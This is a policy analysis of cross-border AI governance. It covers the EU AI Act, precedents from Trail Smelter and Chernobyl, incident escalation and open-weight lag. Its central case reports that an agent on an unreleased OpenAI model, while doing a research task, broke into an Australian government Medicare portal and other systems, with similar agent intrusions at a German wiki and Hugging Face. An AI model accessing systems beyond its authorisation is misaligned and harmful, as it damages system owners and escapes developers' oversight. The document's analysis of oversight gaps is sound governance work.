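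However, the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company that already sells frontier models in Europe must manage its risks properly, and an escape is evidence that it didn't, even if the test itself was exempt.

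This reading is reasonable, but it stretches the text and would be hard to use against a company with no frontier model on the EU market. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI's attack took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines for breaking them.

The gap partly reflects the Act's legal basis. A law about the internal market naturally starts to apply when a product reaches that market. That is early enough for most products, which rarely hurt anyone outside the factory before they go on sale, but a frontier model can attack a company in another country while its developer is still testing it.

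### What spillovers would assign to the EU

The EU's powers already fit the theory imperfectly in other fields before frontier AI. *What does the European Union do?* (Alesina, Angeloni and Schuknecht, 2005) measured how much policy the EU made in each field by counting its laws, court decisions and other official acts. It compared the results with what citizens wanted and with what economic theories like Oates's recommend.

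EU policy-making had grown sharply over 30 years, but much faster in some fields than in others. Some tasks that theory would normally give to the highest level of government, such as defence, had stayed national, and *What does the European Union do?* concludes that the division of powers was partly inconsistent with the theory. By contrast, Weyerstrass (2020) argues that farm policy, the largest item in the EU budget, should in theory belong to member countries.

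Counting legal acts is a crude measure, because a minor fisheries decision can count as much as the whole AI Act. But the pattern suggests that the EU's powers follow its history as a common market at least as much as they follow spillovers between countries. The AI Act continues this pattern. It covers frontier models because companies sell them, but excludes AI systems that governments use only for defence or national security, even though an accident with a military system could cross borders just as easily.

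### The EU's shares of the benefits and costs

If a catastrophe would endanger everyone equally, about 95% of the people whom the AI Act might save live outside the EU. The EU's share of the costs again depends on who pays. If developers raised prices for customers everywhere, the EU would bear roughly 18% of the cost, which is about its share of the world's economic output. It would then accept only rules whose total benefits were more than three times their total costs. If the cost fell mainly on the developers' owners and staff, most of whom live in the United States, the EU might bear only 3%, though that figure is a guess. It would then accept rules whose total benefits were little more than half their total costs.

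Both mismatches are smaller than California's could be, because few leading developers have their headquarters in Europe. France's Mistral is the best-known exception. With fewer jobs and less tax revenue at stake, European governments have less reason than California to spare the industry and are more tempted to impose costs that fall outside Europe. Fines add to the temptation, because those imposed under the AI Office's new powers over AI systems go into the EU budget.

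Distance from the developers also makes enforcement harder. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But the inspection powers in the Omnibus apply only to premises inside the EU. If a developer had sales staff in Dublin but kept its researchers and most of the relevant records in San Francisco, officials could inspect only the Dublin office.

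### The Brussels effect

The EU can influence how companies build models for the rest of the world, much as California's car standards spread to other states. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The chapter *The European Union’s AI Act* describes this influence as one of the advantages the EU hoped to gain by legislating first.

How much an EU rule helps people outside the EU depends on what it requires. If a developer tests a model more thoroughly for the AI Office and fixes the problems it finds, users in Brazil get the safer model too, but a filter or warning added only for European users doesn't help them. A confidential report to the AI Office helps Brazilian users only if officials act on it or pass on a warning.

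A company can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new Llama models from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. When this happens, Europeans lose access to the product but, as with a shutdown order limited to California, are hardly any safer from a catastrophe. The EU's power to ban a model from its market is therefore useful against catastrophic risks mainly as a threat.

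The strength of the threat depends on how much the European market is worth to a developer. Suppose Europe brings a developer $4 billion a year in profit. The developer might accept a worldwide change that cost it $500 million a year, but it would leave Europe before accepting one that cost $10 billion. Extra testing would probably cost less than leaving Europe. Halting the training of its most advanced models could easily cost more, especially if the developer expected its rivals to continue.

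Other governments can also retaliate. Americans who object to a Californian rule can ask Congress to override it, but no legislature can override an EU rule on their behalf, so the United States has used trade pressure instead. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, as The Next Web reports. A large AI Act fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same response, and the tariffs would hurt European carmakers and farmers.

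The Brussels effect is weakest for models that companies never sell. A developer that used its most capable model only internally, to do research or build a successor, would have no European sales of that model to lose. The Commission could still threaten the developer's other products, but it would first have to show that the Act covered the model.

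## An AI agent's breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an AI agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on the national health insurance scheme.

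The direct harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agent also got into three other systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

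### Who knew, and when

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about three months after it happened. The delay had three parts.

| Period, in Australian dates | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet found the breach among billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach but had not told Australia |
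| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the Prime Minister's office didn't know |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations on 23 September.

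A legal deadline for notification would have shortened only the second part of the delay. OpenAI needed to monitor its agents better to shorten the first part, and Australia needed a contact point staffed at all hours to shorten the third.

Both the Australian government and OpenAI already knew that AI agents could break into outside systems. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the attack on Hugging Face, unaware that another OpenAI agent had entered a government portal five weeks earlier. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also kept quiet for weeks about agents that took over a German wiki site. On 5 September the company promised a framework for reporting such incidents and said it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide, according to *OpenAI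 reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (MLex, 2026). It emailed the public inbox on 10 September.

### What each country could do

The breach happened on a server in Australia, but the company that could have prevented it was in California. That divided each of the seven jobs of oversight between two countries.

| Job | What Australia could do alone | What only the home country could compel | What a duty between states could add |
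|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Search its own servers' records | Hand over records held only in the United States | A prompt warning |
| Setting standards | Secure its own websites and regulate companies that do business in Australia | Regulate training by a company with no Australian business | Common minimum rules |
| Testing models | Examine models on sale in Australia | Open unreleased models to inspectors | Shared test results |
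| Authorising release | Refuse sales in Australia | Stop internal use | Notice of a refusal elsewhere |
| Responding to incidents | Repair the portal | Stop the agent and look for similar cases | Contacts available at all hours |
| Enforcing rules | Fine a company with Australian assets | Search premises and make arrests in the United States | Help with evidence and extradition |
| Compensating victims | Hear claims in Australian courts | Seize American assets to pay a judgment | Recognition of each other's judgments |

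Australia could repair the portal on its own, but it could do little about a model it didn't know existed. The power to refuse the model's release would not have helped, because the model did the damage before it was ready for release. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model also lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products.

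Australia's computer-crime law covers conduct abroad that has results in Australia, so jurisdiction was less of an obstacle than it might seem. But the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised, and OpenAI says the incident was unintentional. Privacy law requires an organisation to report a breach of personal information that it holds. That duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach.

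California's SB 53 probably didn't require a report, since nobody died or was injured. The act also doesn't require the state to pass reports on to foreign governments. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that Chinese frameworks also require rapid reports of serious incidents, but a victim abroad may never hear of them.

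### Australia's proposals

On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted them all. It withheld the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach safety duties, fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models by Australia's AI Safety Institute.

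The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It had already announced an AI bill in July, as the Broome Advertiser's *Anthony Albanese unveils world first AI framework* reports, so the breach added to an existing plan. One duty under consideration is to maintain security at every stage of development, which would cover a model still in training. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents before release.

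The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. The new offence would remove the need to prove that anyone intended the breach. It would also rule out the argument that someone, in Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke's words, "didn't know the computer was loaded".

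A criminal offence could also make companies less willing to report incidents. The same review recommends exploring protections for those who disclose incidents and near misses. These would be modelled on existing limits on what officials may do with information from victims of cyberattacks. If the protection is too broad, a company could escape punishment by confessing, and if it is too narrow, a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the report but let prosecutors use evidence they find independently.

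Australia is well placed to adopt a notification rule by itself. A warning about an Australian website mostly benefits Australians, and sending one takes a company little effort. Rules on training are harder to justify on national interest alone, because Australia has only about 0.3% of the world's people.

### The Trail Smelter arbitration

The best-known precedent for holding a country responsible for damage across its border concerns air pollution. From the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border, damaged crops and trees in Washington state. Farmers there had little hope of suing in British Columbia because its courts generally didn't hear claims over damage to foreign land, so the American government took up their complaint.

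Canada agreed by treaty in 1935 to pay $350,000 for past damage and to let a tribunal decide the remaining questions. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it ruled that no country may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It also set limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the season and the weather. An international body had set operating rules for a private company, which American states had rarely managed to do to polluters in other American states.

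The Medicare breach would pass the tribunal's test on evidence, because OpenAI admitted it, but would probably fail on seriousness. Albanese called its direct implications minor. A breach that shut down hospitals would be a much stronger case.

Australia would also need the United States to agree to arbitration. Canada had some reason to agree, since smoke from Detroit's factories drifted into Ontario and a rule might one day help Canadians. Even so, the final ruling came 14 years after Washington first took up the complaint. Victims must also know about the harm to seek compensation. The farmers could see their trees dying, whereas Services Australia learned of the intrusion from the company responsible.

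### The early-notification convention after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union didn't warn its neighbours after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. Two days later, the radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion.

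The convention applies when a release of radioactive material crosses, or may cross, a border and could affect safety in another country. The country where the accident happens must immediately tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then send them whatever information would help them limit the harm. Each member names a contact point available at all times. Australia had no equivalent when OpenAI's email arrived. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

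A similar convention for AI would need an extra step, because the company would have to tell its own government before that government could tell anyone else. Governments license nuclear plants and normally hear about accidents quickly, but the American government may not know what a private company's agent has done. Australia's proposal avoids this step by making the company notify the harmed country directly, though a company whose agents had entered systems in 30 countries might then face 30 different deadlines and forms.

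A home country has little reason to impose a duty to warn foreigners unless other countries do the same. Suppose American agents break into 20 foreign systems a year, foreign agents break into five American ones, and each warning costs the sender's country $100,000 and saves the victim $1 million. If the United States acted alone, it would pay $2 million and get nothing back. Under a mutual duty, it would pay the same $2 million and receive warnings worth $5 million. But if foreign agents broke into only one American system a year, the United States would lose $1 million under a mutual duty, although the world would gain $18.9 million. A mutual duty is therefore hardest to agree on when one country is home to most of the developers.

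Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests drafting treaties in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly in a crisis. It also recommends giving public AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to crises. The Chernobyl convention supports drafting early, since governments agreed on it quickly and could move even faster if they already had a text. However, that convention mainly requires states to share information, and a treaty that restricted what companies may build would be much harder to agree on.

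### Deciding when to escalate an incident

A duty to warn other countries about every AI failure would bury the important warnings. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) say that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an incident needs more than a national response. They propose a sequence of eight tests to determine whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, alert other countries, or discard it. Each government would still choose its own response.

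An alert seems like the right response to the Medicare breach. Australia could repair the portal without international coordination, but other governments needed to know that the company's agents were getting into websites during training so they could check their own websites.

The breach also shows why judging incidents one at a time is risky. The German wiki, Hugging Face and the Australian portal were in different countries, and each incident might look too small to escalate, but together they suggest a fault in how OpenAI contained its agents. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that definitions of an incident must include patterns, and that the people applying the tests must have the data to do so.

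*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* describes a trial of the eight criteria on ten cases, some real and some constructed, including cyberattacks, weapons risks and psychological harm. Gaps in definitions or data created systematic blind spots later in the process. In the Australian case, even perfect criteria would not have helped before August, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the incident. Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would miss an incident or raise a false alarm.

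### Liability that stops at the border

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that liability law tied to national territory is inadequate for AI harms that cross borders. A victim must establish which country's courts can hear the case and which country's law applies, and then prove how an opaque system caused the damage. Compensation rules and the quality of courts also vary widely between countries.

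Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model anyone can download. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a patient can probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer is liable too. If the local company has no money, the patient may get nothing.

One possible model is nuclear liability. Tran explains that a 1957 American law made plant operators strictly liable, so victims didn't have to prove carelessness. Private insurance paid first, up to a limit, and the federal government backed that insurance. International nuclear agreements similarly direct claims to the operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. Tran doesn't propose a particular scheme, but warns that public guarantees for AI companies could leave taxpayers with the losses while shareholders keep the profits.

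The argument is convincing for long supply chains, but the Medicare breach is a poor example of it. OpenAI built the model, ran the agent and admitted what happened, so there was little doubt about whom to sue. Compensation mattered less than usual because the known losses were small. Strict liability could still help in a worse case, because Australia wouldn't have to prove carelessness with evidence that OpenAI holds.

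### Whether Australia already had enough leverage

A sceptic could say that Australia needs no treaty because it can already put pressure on OpenAI. The company's behaviour after the breach became public supports this. It apologised, promised money for cyber-defence and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support mandatory reporting. Its rival Anthropic told the inquiry that it would have reported such a breach within days.

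OpenAI has business reasons to cooperate, since AI companies want public approval for data centres and research labs in Australia. But the government wants that investment too. In August, a month before the government learned of the breach, Albanese said he hoped to attract frontier AI companies and large data centres for training models, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). If the government carried out a threat to turn these companies away, it would lose investment it wants. Australia's economy is also about a tenth the size of the EU's, so a developer would lose less by leaving Australia than by leaving the EU. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the inquiry.

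An Australian agency could strengthen its contracts for AI services by requiring suppliers to report incidents that affect any government system, including those caused by models the agency hasn't bought. This would need no new law, but it wouldn't bind developers that sell nothing to the government.

The bigger difficulty is that Australia had no leverage until it knew about the breach. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost business, and the government had a 10% chance of finding out some other way. A company that cared only about money would disclose the incident only if the fine for concealing it were above $200 million. If American inspectors could see the company's records and pass on what they found, the chance of discovery might rise to 50%, and a fine just above $40 million would be enough. Protecting companies that report incidents could also help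 by lowering the cost of disclosure.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that these companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants their leaders to be criminally liable. Criminal liability might frighten executives more than a fine, but Australia would usually need American help to arrest someone in San Francisco. Domestic law is therefore more useful against companies with staff and assets in Australia. A small country with few paying customers and no data-centre sites that developers want would have very little leverage over them, even if it learned of a breach the same day.

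## Which parts of AI oversight need international agreement

Australia can make a company report a breach, but it needs American help to inspect the company's unreleased models. An agreement between the two governments could provide that help. International cooperation is complex and costly, and not every AI problem needs it, so *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of AI oversight would gain most from it. Cooperation can range from sharing test methods to signing a binding treaty.

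### Four reasons to cooperate

Dennis and colleagues consider four factors that give countries a reason to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity and interoperability.

Cross-border externalities are spillovers between countries, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the growth of global AI initiatives to these spillovers and to companies developing AI across several countries.

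Regulatory arbitrage means avoiding a rule by moving to a place with a looser one. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax. Lancieri's *AI regulation* studies how companies and countries protect their interests in the competition over AI rules. In its simplest model, a government regulates harmful conduct at home, companies either comply or try to evade the rule, and the government then tolerates some evasion or extends the rule across borders.

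A company can't escape a country's rules on sales by moving its offices, but it may escape rules on training or internal use by training its models in another country. If both countries adopt the same rule, the rule gives the company no reason to move. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may also hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI industry if they think others won't follow. An agreement could reassure them that others will.

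Some governments have nobody who can examine a model or investigate an incident. This matters to other countries if the resulting harm could cross borders. For example, a country that can't supervise its suppliers of laboratory materials could become the place where someone orders the ingredients for a weapon. If the harm would stay within the country, it may need training and money more than an international agreement.

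Interoperability means that national rules and technical standards are compatible. *Position* (2026) warns that a company may have to pay for duplicate assessments if one country classifies its AI system as low risk and another as high risk. If ten countries each require a $2 million assessment, a company would save $18 million if they accepted each other's results. But this would let companies choose the most lenient assessor, and one country that approved everything would undermine oversight in the other nine. Countries that recognise each other's assessments therefore need a minimum standard for assessors.

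### The nine policy areas

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international cooperation in five areas and lower or mixed benefits in four. The examples and probable reasons in the table are interpretations, not part of their ratings.

| Policy area | What countries might agree on | Benefits of cooperation | Probable main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Checks on customers who rent enough computing to train a frontier model | Strong | A customer can rent from a provider in a laxer country |
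| Content provenance | Labels showing whether AI made an image or recording | Strong | Platforms everywhere need to read the same labels |
| Model evaluations | Common tests for dangerous abilities | Strong | Few countries have the skills, but all can use the results |
| Incident monitoring | Shared reports and warnings | Strong | One fault can cause harm in many countries |
| Risk management protocols | Minimum contents for safety frameworks | Strong | Developers sell the same model in many countries |
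| Data privacy | Limits on the use of personal data | Lower or mixed | Countries disagree about privacy |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed | Copyright and privacy laws differ |
| Chip distribution | Limits on who can buy advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed | Rival countries have opposing interests |
| Bias mitigation | Standards for fair treatment | Lower or mixed | Most victims live where the system is in use |

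*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the paper, recommends that countries govern the four lower-rated areas nationally or with less international involvement. This makes sense for bias, since Colorado can protect its own job applicants and India may need to address caste discrimination that a standard written in Europe would overlook.

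Chip distribution is a harder case. A country that buys enough chips to train a dangerous model can affect the whole world, so the spillover may be very large. But the benefits of an agreement look mixed because exporters and buyers disagree about who should have the chips. A low rating is therefore a good reason to leave a problem to individual countries only if the problem is local, not if it is global but hard to agree on.

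### How the ratings have held up

The Medicare breach strongly supports the high rating for incident monitoring, since Australia didn't know about the intrusion until an American company reported it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for joint investigations and a common way to classify AI risks, similar to the international scale for nuclear accidents. A scale would help governments compare known incidents, but they would still need companies to report new ones.

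Governments have begun to converge on risk management without a treaty. Bengio and colleagues list the EU's code of practice, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and a reporting system set up by the G7 group of rich democracies. These efforts share some methods but don't set a common limit on acceptable risk. A treaty could set one, although governments that tolerate different amounts of risk might agree only on a weak limit.

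The rating for content provenance now looks optimistic. Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove or alter watermarks (hidden patterns in AI-generated content) and the information attached to a file. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends a global network for tracing AI content, which would therefore work better on honest users than on determined fraudsters.

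Overseeing compute providers may require only a few countries to take part. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The United States could therefore supervise most of it alone. Other countries would still matter if customers moved to providers there to avoid American checks.

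Bengio and colleagues use the same four factors to explain why countries might coordinate, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Stephen Clare helped write both works. They also say that coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces the variety of rules that countries can try, and makes rules harder to adapt to each country's culture and institutions. It can also require long negotiations between governments with different priorities. They don't settle which subjects justify these drawbacks.

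### Total effort, the weakest link and the best single effort

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that when a problem spills over between countries, the number that have to cooperate depends on how their separate efforts combine. In one of his examples, the people of a low-lying island each build a section of the sea wall, and the lowest section determines whether everyone floods. Scott Barrett later applied similar distinctions to global problems such as climate change, disease and asteroids.

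Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 4 and 1 to deal with a shared problem.

| What determines the result | Protection everyone receives | Which country can improve it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 15 | Any of them | Cutting emissions from computing |
| Weakest link | 1 | The one making an effort of 1 | Keeping a dangerous model off the internet |
| Best single effort | 10 | The one making an effort of 10, or one that overtakes it | Safety research that anyone can use |

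If the middle country raises its effort from 4 to 5, the total rises to 16, but the lowest and highest efforts stay the same. An agreement that omits one country could be very useful for cutting emissions but almost useless for containing a dangerous downloadable model.

#### Emissions from computing

Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide from computing causes $200 of damage worldwide, and one country bears 15% of that damage. If that country counts only its own losses, it will pay up to $30 to avoid emitting a tonne. If an agreement made every country count the full damage, the country would pay up to $200. Even if some countries refuse to join, the others still reduce the damage by cutting their own emissions.

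Together, the United States and China could deal with most of the emissions from AI computing, but growth could quickly offset their efforts. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If countries halved the emissions from each unit of new capacity, nine months of growth would return emissions from each quarter's additions to their original level.

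Cutting data centres' carbon emissions doesn't require an agreement specifically about AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a data centre or a steelworks, so a general carbon price would cover both and encourage the cheapest cuts first. Limits on computing alone could force expensive cuts at data centres while leaving cheaper ones at steelworks undone.

#### Dangerous models that anyone can download

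Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If developers in one country release a dangerous one, people everywhere can copy it, however strict other countries' rules are. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. Everyone's protection therefore depends on the laxest country whose developers can build such a model.

Smallpox was a similar problem, since one country with the virus could reinfect the rest. Its last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, after rich countries had helped pay for vaccination in poor ones. The vaccination campaign had to reach every country where smallpox was spreading, whereas far fewer countries can build a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues report that about 65% of notable models in 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China. These countries can afford restraint without outside help, but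 they have to be willing to exercise it.

Suppose withholding a dangerous model costs a country $10 billion in lost business and influence, while keeping all such models off the internet saves it $30 billion in damage. If its rival also withholds, the country is $20 billion better off withholding than publishing. If its rival publishes, withholding loses the country $10 billion and doesn't prevent the damage. If both countries face these incentives, they might both withhold or both publish, and either choice would be sensible given what the other country does. An agreement could help just by assuring each country that the other will withhold.

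The problem is harder if one country would save only $5 billion. That country would publish even if its rival withheld. To prevent this, the rival would have to pay it more than $5 billion or threaten it with a similar loss, which could still be a good deal for a rival with $200 billion at stake.

Governments also have to decide what is too dangerous to publish. One approach, described by Bengio and colleagues, is to judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing models. They warn that small additions can build up. If each release raises the risk by 5%, ten releases raise it by 63%. Each release also makes the next one look safer by comparison, so if several countries use this approach, the least cautious one gradually lowers the standard for everyone.

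Open-weight models have benefits, so an agreement should cover only the most dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues mention that open weights let researchers study models for flaws, people adapt them to minority languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own computers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, describes East African farmers using a small model on a phone to diagnose disease in cassava plants. A ban on all downloads would take such tools away without making a pandemic less likely.

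#### Safety research

If one country's researchers find a reliable way to stop models from helping to make biological weapons, developers everywhere can use it. If the research cost $2 billion and saved the United States alone $5 billion, the United States would have reason to pay for it without an agreement, even though other countries would also gain.

It may still be worth paying for several attempts. A single project with a 30% chance of success will probably fail, but with three independent projects that each have the same chance, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. Governments could agree to fund different approaches and share the results, which would be much easier than agreeing on what companies may build.

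One country can discover a safety method, but many countries may have to require developers to use it. The method doesn't protect anyone from a model whose developer doesn't apply it, and users may be able to remove it from a model they can download.

### How long one country's rule can hold back a capability

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, gives a rough estimate of how long a national rule can work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

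Hacking ability takes longer to spread. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, was six to seven months behind the frontier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

If the United States required its companies to keep a dangerous ability behind safeguards on their own servers, but Chinese companies remained free to publish models with the same ability, the rule would only delay the ability's spread. Assuming Chinese models continued to trail American ones by the same amount, the delay would be about three months for a general ability and about six and a half months for a hacking ability.

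A different rule would stop companies from publishing highly capable models for download. The table applies Raschka's figures to that rule, on the assumption that a ban in one country doesn't slow developers in another.

| Countries that ban publishing | Gap on 3 December |
|---|---|
| None | 93 days |
| United States only | 93 days |
| China only | Between 93 and 177 days |
| Both | At least 93 days, depending on the best model from elsewhere |

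The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so an American ban would not have affected it. A Chinese ban could have added as many as 84 days, but fewer if a developer in a third country had a better model than Amazon's. These figures suggest that a US-only ban would have given little protection against the most capable downloadable models and would have cost American companies business. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it.

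The estimates are uncertain. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the delay before anyone can download a model with the same ability may be longer than these gaps suggest. The gap also changes between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November, then fell further behind. If open-weight developers learn partly from closed models, a rule that kept closed models off the market could slow open-weight developers too.

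Even a short delay can be valuable if people use it to prepare. Suppose an ability would cause $1 billion of damage a month until companies repaired their software, which takes ten months from the day a closed model first shows the ability. If everyone could use the ability from that day, the damage would be $10 billion. A three-month delay would reduce it to $7 billion, and a delay of six and a half months to $3.5 billion. If nobody made repairs during the delay, the same damage would come later.

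Repairs also have to reach users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found in a test that an open-weight model could work out how to attack a widely used web browser from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered. After a wave of serious software flaws emerged in October, Lambert (2026) suggested in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the strain on security teams might be a sign that the system was working, since people were rushing to repair the internet. A delay of a few months can help with such repairs, but it would be worth less against a pandemic because vaccines can take much longer to develop and produce.

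### The missing world authority

Oates's guideline can identify the right level of government for a task even when no institution exists at that level to do it. Under the guideline, protection against a pandemic or a dangerous downloadable model is a job for a world government. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate even efforts to make countries' AI rules and standards compatible.

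*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that the only effective way to control a spillover is for all the countries it affects to coordinate. This is nearly right for downloadable models, because one country outside the agreement can undo what the others have done. The claim is too strong for emissions or research, where a few countries can do a great deal.

States can create wider authority only by consent, and the share test shows why they might refuse. Suppose a treaty would prevent $400 billion of harm at a cost of $100 billion, but the country with most of the developers would get 10% of the benefit and bear 60% of the cost. That country would lose $20 billion on balance, so it would refuse, even though the world would be $300 billion better off. The other countries would gain $320 billion after costs and could easily pay it to join. But each would rather let another country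 pay, and voters might object to subsidising one of the richest countries in the world.

National governments solve this problem by taxing and by outvoting the minority, but a treaty organisation can do either only if its members have already given it the power.

#### How much an international union should do

Alberto Alesina, Ignazio Angeloni and Federico Etro studied this choice in a 2005 paper on international unions, meaning groups of countries that decide some policies together. Members face the same trade-off between spillovers and local preferences as the districts in Oates's theory. Alesina and his colleagues conclude that a union with many common policies will attract fewer members than one with only a few. Unions can also have more members when countries want similar policies.

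The table illustrates the argument with invented figures for what each country would gain or lose, in billions of dollars, from joining a union with common rules on one or both subjects.

| Country | Dangerous models | Online content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +1 | +7 |
| B | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| C | +2 | −5 | −3 |

All three would join a union that dealt only with dangerous models, for a combined gain of $12 billion. If the union also regulated online content, C would stay out. C's developers could then publish a dangerous model, and the other two would lose much of the protection they joined for. The others could pay C $4 billion to accept both sets of rules, but the combined gain would be only $5 billion, so leaving out online content would be better.

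*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a central AI organisation. Such a body could be more efficient and carry more political weight than many small ones, but it could also be slow and hard to reform. That is a serious danger for a body that has to keep up with AI, particularly if changing its rules required every member's consent.

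#### A narrow binding core

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, July 2026), a paper from the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes a system that fits this argument well. It is modeled on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system and left most other banking rules to individual countries.

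Stauffacher would divide AI governance into three layers. Binding rules would cover only loss of control over frontier systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Below them, countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, formats for incident reports and documentation. Each country would keep full control over everything else, including data policy, content rules and how people may use AI.

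The proposal is broadly consistent with Dennis and colleagues on model evaluations, incident monitoring and data privacy, but its voluntary layer seems too weak for incident reports. A shared format saves work for a company that wants to report, but the Medicare breach shows that a company can wait weeks to do so. A duty to warn the victim's country would also need to be binding.

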